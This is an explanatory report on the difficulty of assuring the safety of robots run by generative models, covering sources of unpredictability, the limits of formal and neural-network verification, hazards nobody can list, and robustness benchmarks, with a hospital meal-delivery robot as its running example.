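# Assuring robots that run on generative models in changing environments

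## Generative models in robots and what assurance means

A generative model is a computer program, such as a chatbot, that produces new text, images, plans or movements, usually by sampling from probabilities it has learned from a large body of examples. Roboticists now also put these models inside robots, where their output can lead to physical actions such as grasping a cup. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers have long practised it on railways, aircraft and factory machines, but they mostly assume that they know in advance what the machine can do, and generative models weaken that assumption.

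Most working robots still satisfy it. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) counts around 5 million single-purpose industrial units in use, on jobs such as spray-painting cars. A welding arm bolted to a factory floor, for example, follows a path that an engineer wrote and can read. A fence keeps people out of its reach, and opening the gate stops the arm. The safety questions are narrow: does the path stay inside the cell, and does the gate switch work? If somebody leaves a car body half a metre out of place, the arm will miss it, but anybody could have predicted that failure from the program.

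When someone gives a robot an open-ended instruction in ordinary language, its software composes the behaviour at that moment instead of following a stored path. The robot often does this near people, with no fence between them.

### Three jobs for generative models

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles for foundation models, the large, broadly trained networks behind today's generative systems. In a robot, these roles are describing the scene (perception), writing a plan (reasoning) and producing the movements (action).

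For the first job, a model describes what camera images show. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER ("embodied reasoning") models do this. Google DeepMind (2026) presented version 1.6 in April as better than its predecessor at pointing to objects, counting them and detecting whether a task had succeeded, and newly able to read gauges. ER 2 replaced it in July, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. ER 2's accuracy varied by task in company tests reported by Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when an action should stop or was complete, but when asked how far along a task was, in steps of 20%, it gave the right step only 57.4% of the time. Some robots store the description as a scene graph, a map of objects, their states and their relations, and use it to plan.

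The planner turns an instruction into a sequence of steps. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of designs. SayCan, from 2022, chooses one skill at a time from a fixed menu, weighting each by a learned estimate of whether it can succeed from the current state. In Code as Policies, from a year later, the language model writes a Python program, which can contain its own loops and checks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how ER 2, a current planner, works out the steps, passes the movements to a second model and tracks progress over tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

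That second model is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in text, images and information about the robot, and outputs a series of robot actions (Construction Physics, *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*). A recent example is Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls DeepMind's most capable VLA. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* describes a platform that combines the ER planner with the movement model, so the jobs are less clearly separated in products than in theory.

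Version 2.5 has also worked in factories. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid at two Mercedes-Benz plants picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, with 96% success. That figure comes from DeepMind itself, based on what it calls a pilot, and the robot's maker attributes much of the improvement to a few weeks of additional training. The result is good evidence about bracket-sorting but much weaker evidence about a robot that must do whatever a stranger asks. DeepMind's managers seem to agree. UA.News quotes one as expecting the remaining 4% to be difficult, and reports that Parada described a choice between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks.

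A small error rate matters more when a robot acts often. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

### A robot with a meal tray

A hypothetical hospital delivery robot will serve as an example, simple enough to try each assurance method on in turn. It has a wheeled base, cameras and one arm. A nurse tells it, "Take a hot meal tray to room 7."

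A vision-language model generates a scene graph from the camera images. The graph lists the tray (hot, on the pantry counter), the corridor, a drip stand, the door of room 7 (closed), a patient and a bedside table, along with relations such as "tray on counter" and "table beside bed". A language-model planner uses the instruction and the graph to generate the steps: go to the pantry, pick up the tray, drive to room 7, knock, open the door, put the tray on the bedside table. A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls the arm for steps that involve grasping, opening or placing.

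An error at one step in this chain can carry through to later steps. If the scene graph has the wrong room number, the robot will deliver a meal to the wrong patient even if its plan and movements are otherwise correct.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

A robot that runs on a generative model may respond differently to the same instruction on different days. Possible causes are random sampling, sensitivity to small changes in the input, the opacity of the learned function, and unfamiliar situations.

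**Random sampling** is the easiest to see. Many models build their output piece by piece. At each step the network gives every option *i* a score *z_i*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The model then draws one option according to those probabilities. The "temperature" *T* sets how evenly the probability is spread across the options, which may be words in a plan or movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAs that divide each continuous control into bins, so that they can choose a movement the same way they would choose the next word.

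Other VLAs start from random noise and refine it into a whole stretch of movement at once. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, does this by flow matching. The software draws a random starting point *a*(0) and follows a learned velocity,

da/ds = v(a, s, o), from s = 0 to s = 1,

where *o* stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's own state, and *a*(1) is the resulting movement. The randomness has a use. If the examples show two good ways round a drip stand, left and right, a model that always produced their average would steer the arm into the stand.

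Engineers can switch off the randomness by letting *T* shrink towards zero, so that the model always selects the highest-scoring option, or by reusing the same starting noise. Identical inputs then nearly always give identical outputs, though parallel processors can round their sums differently from run to run. This removes sampling as a cause but leaves the other three.

**Sensitivity** to small changes in input limits the benefit of turning sampling off. Suppose that outside room 7 the planner gives "knock" 51% and "open the door" 49%. With sampling on, about half the runs knock. With sampling off, every run knocks, but if a shadow across the door shifts the odds to 49 to 51, every run opens the door without knocking. This repeatability helps only when the input repeats, and a camera on a moving robot almost never captures the same picture twice.

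**Opacity** concerns what people can know about a model before they run it. An engineer can read the welding arm's program line by line, but a VLA's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA, whose weights anyone can download, has 7 billion of them. Having the weights does not let anyone work out what the robot will do across the range of images it might receive. Running the model on one image shows only what it does with that image.

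Customers of hosted models have even less information about them. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that outside developers could adapt its latest models with their own data and run them through a hosted service. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* likens such services to those for language models, where the customer has no access to the weights. Physical Intelligence also advertises that it can update the underlying models rapidly. This is probably good for performance, but a hospital gathering safety evidence may not know which version that evidence applies to.

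**Unfamiliar situations** are the remaining cause. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations used to build a model, or to derive a bound on its errors, and those the robot now meets. Our robot's VLA may have learned from thousands of trays, all on counters, and then find one balanced on a stack of linen. Kim and colleagues judge that vision-language models and VLAs remain brittle under such shifts. The models hallucinate, they locate things poorly in space, and their stated uncertainty is a poor guide to how often they are wrong. The last weakness is arguably the worst, because the robot can be in a situation far from anything in its training without any internal number showing it.

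An observer can learn little from demonstrations about how well a robot handles new situations. Parada writes that the Gemini planner and VLA together can generalise to such situations, and perhaps they can, but Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* notes that DeepMind had specifically trained the model for every task in its launch video.

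### Specification, verification, testing

Assurance gives people confidence that a robot meets its specification, which is a requirement written precisely enough for somebody to check. Two examples are "the tray never tilts by more than 10 degrees while the robot carries it" and "the arm stays still while anyone is within half a metre of it". "Deliver the meal safely" is too vague to be a specification.

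Both of those are physical limits, and Kim and colleagues regard physical limits (collisions, joint ranges, contact forces) as relatively well understood. Requirements that depend on what things are, such as their example of a rule against putting a soft toy on a hot stove, are harder to handle. In a hospital, it might be a rule against setting a hot tray on a patient's lap. No bound on angles or distances captures that rule until the robot has recognised the patient and the lap, and the part of our robot that recognises them is itself a generative model.

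People also write the wrong specification. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed runs in which about a quarter had a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it, so some of those robots may have followed their instructions exactly.

Verification means showing that a system, plan or movement meets its specification. A mathematical proof can do this for every case within a model of the robot and its surroundings, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and judging the results. It needs no model of the physics, but its evidence comes only from the cases tried, and for robots even those are hard to obtain. Li and colleagues point out that a software test suite usually comes with the code and is easy to rerun, whereas a physical test takes robot time and someone has to build a way to judge the result.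 Simulated tests are easier to run, though a robot may behave differently in simulation than in the real world.

The judge can also be wrong. Li and colleagues report one benchmark in which the best of thirteen automatic detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when deciding whether a robot had handled an object successfully. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes and failures that a detector identifies correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

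A test score also applies only to the conditions that produced it. In DeepMind figures reported by Innovation Post, the same humanoid with the same model picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. The floor may just be harder to reach, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Still, a single success rate for picking up objects would mislead a hospital that needs a robot to retrieve things patients drop on the floor.

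Assurance requires more than verification. Someone must also argue that the specifications are the right ones, that they have no serious gaps, and that the evidence still applies where the robot works. Our robot could meet every specification and still be dangerous because nobody thought of the oxygen hose on the floor of room 7.

### How DARPA states the problem

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has a programme called SAFRON that addresses this problem. DARPA says existing autonomous systems serve tailored applications under narrow and precise operating conditions, whereas foundation models let a robot interpret a complex task in natural language and carry it out in an unconstrained environment, sometimes with no prior examples of the task. It calls current methods for assuring systems with learned components "inadequate" for such robots. It wants assurance against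 behaviours including hallucination, false confidence in reasoning, and jailbreaking, which is a deliberate attack rather than part of ordinary operation. DARPA closed its call for proposals on 13 January 2025 and lists the work as still in progress.

DARPA's summary calls existing methods "inadequate", but it was written to justify funding research and does not explain where each method stops working. Kim and colleagues argue more specifically that classical robot safety assumes constraints that engineers can fix beforehand, while in open settings the hazards depend on context, and the tasks and surroundings combine into more cases than anyone can specify or test. They do not conclude that the older methods are useless. A filter that limits the arm's motion can still prevent collisions, whatever the VLA proposes, if its model of the robot is accurate enough and somebody has defined the unsafe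 states correctly. However, it cannot detect that the tray is going to the wrong room.

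## Why verification gets harder as scenes grow and change

Kim and colleagues worry that tasks and surroundings combine into too many cases. Part of the problem is that the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of objects. If each of n objects can be in any of L places, and objects may share a place, there are L^n arrangements. With 10 places, 5 objects have 10^5 arrangements and 20 objects have 10^20. A computer that checks a million arrangements a second would need a tenth of a second for 5 objects and about three million years for 20.

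A scene graph also records yes-or-no facts, such as "door closed" or "tray hot". Each one doubles the count, so twenty of them multiply it by about a million. Finer positions increase it even more. If it matters whether the tray is at the edge of the table or in the middle, and every place splits into ten spots, the 20 objects have 10^40 arrangements.

Computer scientists call this growth state explosion, where a state is one complete description of the scene. It is the standard obstacle to model checking, which automatically searches every behaviour of a formal model for one that breaks a requirement.

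The raw counts exaggerate the difficulty, though, because the robot can never reach many of the states, and a symbolic model checker can represent a large set of states with one formula instead of visiting them one by one. "Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond" (1990), by Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues, applied this method to digital circuits, whose regular structure keeps the formulas short. A hospital room would probably need longer ones.

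Engineers can also leave objects out of the model. The curtains in room 12, for example, don't affect whether the tray reaches room 7, and each object left out divides the count by L. But engineers have to judge which objects are irrelevant, and they could easily have left out the oxygen hose on the floor of room 7 by mistake.

### Finding a plan and checking one

Classical planning is the simplest formal version of the planner's job. The starting state is known, every action has exactly one result, and nothing moves unless the robot moves it. A list of yes-or-no facts describes the state. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

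Even here, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general, as Tom Bylander proved in 1994. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that plans can be very long. With n facts there are 2^n states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through nearly all of them, for example when the actions can only flip the facts in the order of a binary counter. Twenty facts can then require a plan of over a million steps.

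This theorem is easy to overstate because it describes the worst case, and an everyday task such as delivering lunch does not take a million steps. It also concerns *finding* a plan, whereas a robot with a language-model planner already has one and the remaining problem is to determine whether that plan is acceptable.

Checking one fixed plan takes little compute when the model is known and deterministic. The checker starts from the initial facts. At each step, it confirms the preconditions, applies the effects and tests the new state against the safety rules. For a plan of 20 steps and a scene of 1,000 facts, reading every fact at every step takes 20,000 look-ups, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second. Doubling the number of objects squares the number of possible arrangements but only about doubles the work of this check, because the plan passes through only 21 states.

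Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define the problem in much the same way for software agents and robots that run on language models. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it passes if the states it produces satisfy a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about order and time. They add that a language model generates its plan stochastically and that the plan may be open-ended. The list in the example is fixed, and a crowded scene takes a lot of computation to verify mainly when the list is no longer fixed.

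### Uncertain outcomes and a planner that reacts

Suppose a grasp can end in four ways: the robot holds the tray level, holds it at an angle, drops it, or finds no tray there. A task with 20 steps, each with four possible outcomes, has 4^20 possible histories, or about 10^12. A computer checking a million histories a second would need nearly 13 days to go through them all.

Events outside the robot's control add more branches. If three people in the corridor can each stay put or move to one of three neighbouring spots, they have 64 combined moves at each step, not counting the robot's own actions.

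A well-known way to reduce the checking is to merge histories that end in the same state. If what happens next depends only on the current state, the checker doesn't need to track how the robot got there, and the work grows with the number of distinct states instead of the number of histories. This suits a conventional controller much better than a language-model planner, because engineers often feed such a planner a record of earlier steps and failed attempts. Two runs can then reach the same physical scene and still get different next steps, perhaps because the robot dropped a cup in one of them. The record therefore has to count as part of the state, and hardly any histories merge. Giving the planner only a short summary of the present scene would make merging possible again, but the robot might then keep repeating the same failed grasp.

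Verifying each step separately instead may not be enough. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026, a different team from the Kim and colleagues above), reports that failures in long manipulation tasks can be delayed, compounding and only partly observable. Our robot might grip the tray slightly off-centre in the pantry, carry it down the corridor without trouble and tip it only when the arm reaches over the bed. Each step would look fine when it happened. But a centred grip is a hidden precondition for putting the tray down safely, and nobody made it part of the requirement for picking the tray up.

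Kim, Park and colleagues also find that formal support is weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact. They compare manipulation, navigation and walking on five sources of difficulty, including long duration, contact and hidden unsafe behaviour. Manipulation is the only one for which all five are central. A robot that only drove around the ward would be easier to verify than one that also served meals.

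Checking steps separately therefore takes little computation but misses failures that span several steps, while checking whole histories catches those failures but may never finish. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that combined five properties: soundness (it never passes an unsafe plan), completeness (it always recognises a safe one), scalability, semantic grounding (roughly, formal terms that match what people mean) and an agent that remains useful. They rate the evidence for most of their main claims as very uncertain because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

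### Facts that expire

Even a perfect check describes the scene as it was when the robot last looked. Suppose that the plan depends on m facts, and that each changes independently at an average rate r. One fact stays unchanged for a time t with probability exp(−rt), so the probability that all of them do is

P(all still hold) = exp(−mrt)

Suppose each fact changes once every 100 minutes on average and a delivery takes 5 minutes. For ten facts, mrt is 10 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.5, and the probability that none changes during the delivery is 61%. For forty facts, it is 14%. A plan depends on forty facts if it uses the position and condition of only twenty objects.

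The same formula gives the time before the robot should look again. To keep the probability above 90%, it has to recheck ten facts within about 63 seconds and forty facts within about 16. If a thorough verification of the forty-fact plan takes a minute, there is a one-in-three chance that something has changed before the result arrives. A more exhaustive check can therefore give less assurance about the room's current state.

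These numbers depend on assumptions that no real ward satisfies. Facts change at different rates, so mr should be the sum of the individual rates. The walls add almost nothing to that sum, while a patient who shifts position every ten minutes adds as much as ten of the slower facts, so it makes sense to verify the floor plan once and check the patient's position just before the arm moves.

Changes also come in clusters. When visiting hours start, doors open, chairs move and people arrive at once. The formula therefore underestimates the chance that nothing has changed. If all forty facts always changed together, that chance after 5 minutes would be exp(−0.05), or 95%. For a real ward it is probably between 14% and 95%, and only measurements there could narrow the range.

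An expired fact is not always a problem. For example, the robot no longer needs "tray on counter" to be true once it has picked up the tray. The formula gives the chance that the verified description is out of date, not the chance of an accident. It also holds only if the description was correct to begin with, and the generative model that produced it may have made a mistake.

### What neural-network verification proves

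So far the networks have been black boxes that supply facts and steps. An alternative would be to verify the network directly and skip the histories. Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026), in *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report on a March 2026 meeting of specialists. They think methods developed for deterministic software are often insufficient for systems with learned parts, because the models are opaque and engineers lack suitable formal abstractions of them.

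Tools for verifying neural networks do exist, and they prove something quite specific. The user supplies a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The tool then tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

or to find a counterexample. A typical X contains every image that differs from one particular photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and Y requires that the network's label for the image stays the same. A proof covers every image in X.

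Many tools replace each input number with a range and carry the ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range lies inside Y, the property holds. But the ranges tend to come out too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and part of a network computes x − x. The answer is always 0, but simple range arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that such over-approximation leads to "stupid mistakes" but that the approach works well in practice.

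The ReLU, a common unit in these networks, outputs its input if that is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off"). When the ranges are too wide, the tool can analyze the two cases separately and get tighter ranges for each. With k units that could be either on or off, there can be 2^k combinations, so state explosion recurs inside the network.

Each year the field measures how far this scales. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen tools running on standard hardware with a time limit for each problem. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. "Solved" means that the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

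| Network | Parameters | What may vary in the input | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | Two position values, two values for the image's appearance | 60 of 60 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera position or angle, very slightly | 99 of 100 |
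| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, is about 50 times larger. Kim and colleagues list a 5-billion-parameter backbone for π0.6, a later model from the maker of π0, which makes that backbone about 36 times larger than VGGNet16. At four bytes per parameter, OpenVLA's weights would take up 28 gigabytes, too much to fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on the winner's graphics processor.

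OpenVLA is harder to verify than its size alone suggests, because it is built on a transformer language model, and transformers are harder to verify than older designs such as VGGNet16. It has about 92,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the competition's two vision transformers. Those two were deliberately made shallow and narrow, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

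A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but it needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most of the problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a tool that reports false proofs. On two other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, had at least one such answer. Even a correct proof may not hold on the robot, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the processor that runs the network rounds its sums.

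Verification can go further than the competition results show. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies formal bounds to the attention mechanism in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, though only in the first two of its twelve layers. For the second layer, one of its certificates succeeded in 47.9% of cases with an input change of 0.001, compared with 0.2% for the established method CROWN. The limits could shift quickly. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint on verifying large GPT models, and the runner-up in their competition was a tool that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

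The other approach is to build a smaller model of the network and check that model instead. Lei Ma presented an example, LUNA, at the meeting that Zheng and colleagues describe. LUNA records a language model's internal activity, groups it into a manageable number of abstract states and estimates the probabilities of moving between them. Conventional tools can then analyse this smaller model. But LUNA estimates the probabilities from sampled runs, so whatever an analyst proves about the smaller model is only statistical evidence about the language model.

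### Small input sets and large rooms

A bigger verifier would not settle which inputs to put in X. Of the five benchmarks, the indoor recognition one is the closest to a robot's work. It tests whether a network still labels an object correctly when the camera moves, but only for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. A robot rolling at half a metre per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in about 20 microseconds. Each proof covers 0.02 millimetres, so a metre of corridor would take 50,000 proofs, even if the camera faced one way and nothing in the corridor moved.

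The taxiing benchmark replaces the camera with a generative model. The model uses four inputs to generate the image the controller receives. These are the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Having so few inputs makes the problem easy, and nine tools solved all 60 instances. However, the proofs cover only images the model can generate. If its training pictures never included a baggage truck on the taxiway, the proofs probably don't cover one either.

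The same device would be much harder to use in a ward. Two numbers may be enough to describe how a taxiway looks, but a room with twenty movable objects needs at least two for each object's position, plus more for the people, the lighting and whatever visitors bring in. As the scene fills up, either the input set grows until the tool can't finish, or it stays small and leaves out much of what the robot will see.

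A proof that the robot's output barely changes when the pixels barely change does not establish that the original output was right. The collision-advice network is easier to check for correctness because its five inputs are measurements with a meaning, so an engineer can specify ranges of them that must never produce a certain advice. For the rule against setting a hot tray on a patient's lap, X would have to contain every image that shows a lap, and nobody can write that as ranges of pixel values.

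### Hazards that nobody can list

A verifier can only check the requirements it is given. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole process, partly because people make errors when translating requirements into formal language. A more basic problem for open-ended tasks is that nobody can list every hazard.

Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A filter that limits the arm's motion cannot detect that this may be dangerous, because handing over a spoon takes the same motion. The danger depends on the object, on who receives it and on which way the blade points. No list can cover every such combination. With 30 actions, 200 kinds of object and 200 kinds of thing to put them on or next to, there are 1.2 million combinations. Someone who judged one every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 139 days to get through them.

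That would cover only hazards of that one form. Suppose the patient in room 7 is due for an operation and must not eat. Even if the robot keeps the tray level and its arm at a distance, knocks, and goes to the correct room, the delivery is dangerous, because nobody thought to connect the surgical schedule to the meal robot.

Past data is of limited help. Kim and colleagues point out that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so the most serious hazards have the fewest examples. Xi Zheng, one of the organisers of the March meeting, presented work there in which language models extract specifications from traffic rules and accident reports. A hospital could do something similar with its incident reports and would surely find rules that its engineers had missed. But those reports describe mistakes that people made, and a robot may make others. For example, it might rest a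 tray on a sleeping patient, which porters have never needed a written rule to avoid.

Broader rules don't solve the problem either. "Never do anything that could injure a patient" covers even the hazards nobody has thought of, but it can't be checked any more than "deliver the meal safely" can. Zheng and colleagues report that Ruzica Piskac of Yale told the same meeting that legal, policy and ethical considerations can make it hard to formalise a property ahead of time. Her tool, SOID, lets an investigator change what a vehicle observed and ask whether it would have acted differently. This helps to assign responsibility after the event, but it can't prevent a patient's injury.

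Hospitals function without a complete list of hazards for their human staff. A porter relies on training and common sense, and notices a "nil by mouth" sign on a patient's door. A generative planner is attractive for the same reason, since it may recognise a hazard that no engineer wrote down, and may well do so most of the time. But a hospital that relies on this is trusting the judgement of the component that the verification was supposed to check.

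## How far behaviour shifts when the scene changes

A hospital that has to rely on a model's judgement needs to know how often the model goes wrong when the scene differs from the scenes it was trained on. Researchers have measured this mostly for vision-language-action models (VLAs). They take a task the model can already do, change part of the scene, and run the task again, usually in simulation.

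### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects around, mostly on a tabletop. Good VLAs now complete nearly all of them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept the tasks and changed one aspect of the scene at a time:

- the position, angle or field of view of the camera that watches the scene
- the pose in which the arm starts
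- the layout, by adding objects or moving the target
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
- the textures of the table and background
- the image quality, for example by adding blur

The full benchmark has 10,030 variants in five grades of difficulty, and a model normally gets one attempt at each.

The ten models in the original study did badly on some of these changes. OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of the unchanged tasks, but only 59.7% when the camera changed and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. π0 fell further, from 94.2% to 15.8% with the camera change and 6.6% with the different starting pose. New lighting and backgrounds reduced success rates much less.

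Camera placement is part of the explanation. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored only 16.8% under camera changes. The wrist camera moves with the robot's hand, so its close-up view stays much the same when someone shifts the other camera.

Fei and colleagues also examined two kinds of layout change separately. For five of the models, adding objects to the table made little difference to performance, while moving the target caused a large drop. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually was.

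Rewording the instruction also seemed to do little harm, possibly because OpenVLA-OFT sometimes ignored it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the model still did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. LIBERO may have encouraged this, since a model can ignore the instruction if each training scene always comes with the same one. A hospital could easily create the same problem by training our robot on one routine delivery per room.

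### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do better. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on the standard tasks only. It completed 96.75% of those and 80.03% of the 10,030 variants. The model in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) fell from 99.0% on the standard tasks to 82.5% on the variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% for a model that learns to predict future video as well as movements.

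The success rates in percent show how uneven the progress has been:

| What changed | Variants | OpenVLA-OFT, from Fei and colleagues | ABot-M0, from Ma and colleagues | *MachEmbodied-U0* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.1 | 96.8 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Camera | 1,599 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 60.9 |
| Starting pose | 1,550 | 37.2 | 60.8 | 75.7 | 96.2 |
| Layout | 1,525 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 84.5 | 58.4 |
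| Wording | 1,537 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 85.8 | 94.9 | 97.6 | 86.8 |
| Background | 1,076 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 81.9 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 76.7 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 96.4 |

Each of the three newer models still fails on 30% to 42% of variants with the kind of change it handles worst, and that kind differs from model to model. The model with the highest reported total score does worst of the four when objects move, so a ward where visitors often move the furniture might be better off with a model that scores lower overall.

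I would also be careful with that 87.8%.

The paper describes the total as the share of all variants completed, but weighting the seven category scores by the number of variants gives about 83%. The same calculation for π0.5, a successor to π0 in the same results table, gives 85.6%, almost exactly its reported 85.7%. Either the total or a category score is probably wrong, or the mix of variants was non-standard.

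An overall score also averages results from mild and severe changes. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports 90.5% at the easiest grade and 56.3% at the hardest, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 80.4% and 53.3%. The mix of mild and severe changes in a real ward won't necessarily match the benchmark's.

Comparisons between models also depend on how they were trained. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official rule as allowing training only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had trained on LIBERO-Plus data. It scored 92.8% under camera changes, far above the original's 59.7%, but only 30.3% when the starting pose changed. Training on altered scenes can therefore make a model much better at handling one kind of change while leaving it weak on another. It also changes what the score measures, since the model has already practised those kinds of change.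 *ΔWAM* mentions only training on "the official demonstrations", so there is some doubt about which set it used.

Smaller differences in procedure also matter. Outside the wording category, the benchmark's instructions can contain a leftover tag that identifies the change. *SimpleMemVLA* feeds these tags to the model, while *ELMO* (2026) removes them. *ΔWAM* lists two totals for π0, 53.6% and, on a rerun, 69.4%. A gap of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust.

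The 10,030 runs give a fairly precise average, but with one attempt per variant they cannot show whether a model would succeed again in the same scene. Ma and colleagues' files happened to include duplicate results for 101 tasks, and the duplicates disagreed for three. This small check suggests that behaviour is fairly repeatable in the simulator, though a real camera and gripper would add variation.

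### Clutter

*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) measured how extra objects affect both conventional controllers and VLAs. The conventional controller pushes an object across a table and calculates the contacts between everything in the scene. It finished in reasonable time with two to four objects, but took around 1,000 seconds on average with six and more than 4,000 with seven.

LENS uses a vision-language model to identify which objects matter for the task, and drops or merges the rest before the controller starts. With LENS, run times stayed between about 40 and 135 seconds at every level of clutter tested, and the controller succeeded in 39 of 45 runs, compared with 17 of 30 without it.

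A VLA makes more mistakes but doesn't slow down in this way. Liao and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO tasks that involve moving a bowl, then added more bowls. Success fell from 85% to 50%. When LENS painted the irrelevant objects out of the camera image, success rose to 69%. Fei and colleagues had found that extra objects had fairly little effect on several models, but copies of the target are a harder test because the model has to identify which bowl the instruction refers to.

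In simulation, LENS was given exact outlines of the objects. On a real arm, it had to get the outlines from other learned models, but it still helped. The arm had to put a plush fruit into a bowl, with ten runs for each of four fruits. It succeeded in 2 of 40 runs without LENS and 18 of 40 with it. The samples are small, so even the best result, seven successes out of ten with the apple, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

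The recovery introduces a new risk for assurance. When LENS works with a conventional task planner, the collision checks still include the objects LENS drops, but the VLA receives only an image without them. If the vision-language model classified the oxygen hose in room 7 as irrelevant, LENS would erase it from the image, and the VLA would have no way to avoid it.

### Tests on real robots

Real-robot tests in 2026 have mostly changed the same few conditions as simulated tests. *WLA³* (2026) tested six tasks on the AgiBot G1 robot with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. Its model succeeded 81.9% of the time, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5, after both trained on the same demonstrations of those tasks.

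Other results show that even a modest change in the scene can sharply reduce performance. In the real-robot tests in *ΔWAM*, π0.5 averaged 0.73 on a progress score for moving cooking ingredients under normal conditions, but only 0.10 under green light and 0.10 with a new tabletop background. The paper's own model did much better on this task, scoring 0.60 under each change. Each figure averages only three trials, so a single unusual run could change it substantially.

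The numbers are low because testing on real robots is slow. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) is a benchmark built to make real-robot tests cheap and repeatable, with the robot inside a light box. It evaluated seven models in a little over 800 runs of 90 seconds each, including set-up runs, which still allowed only one attempt per model at each variant of a task. At that pace, testing a single model on the 10,030 variants of LIBERO-Plus would take about 250 hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to reset objects between runs.

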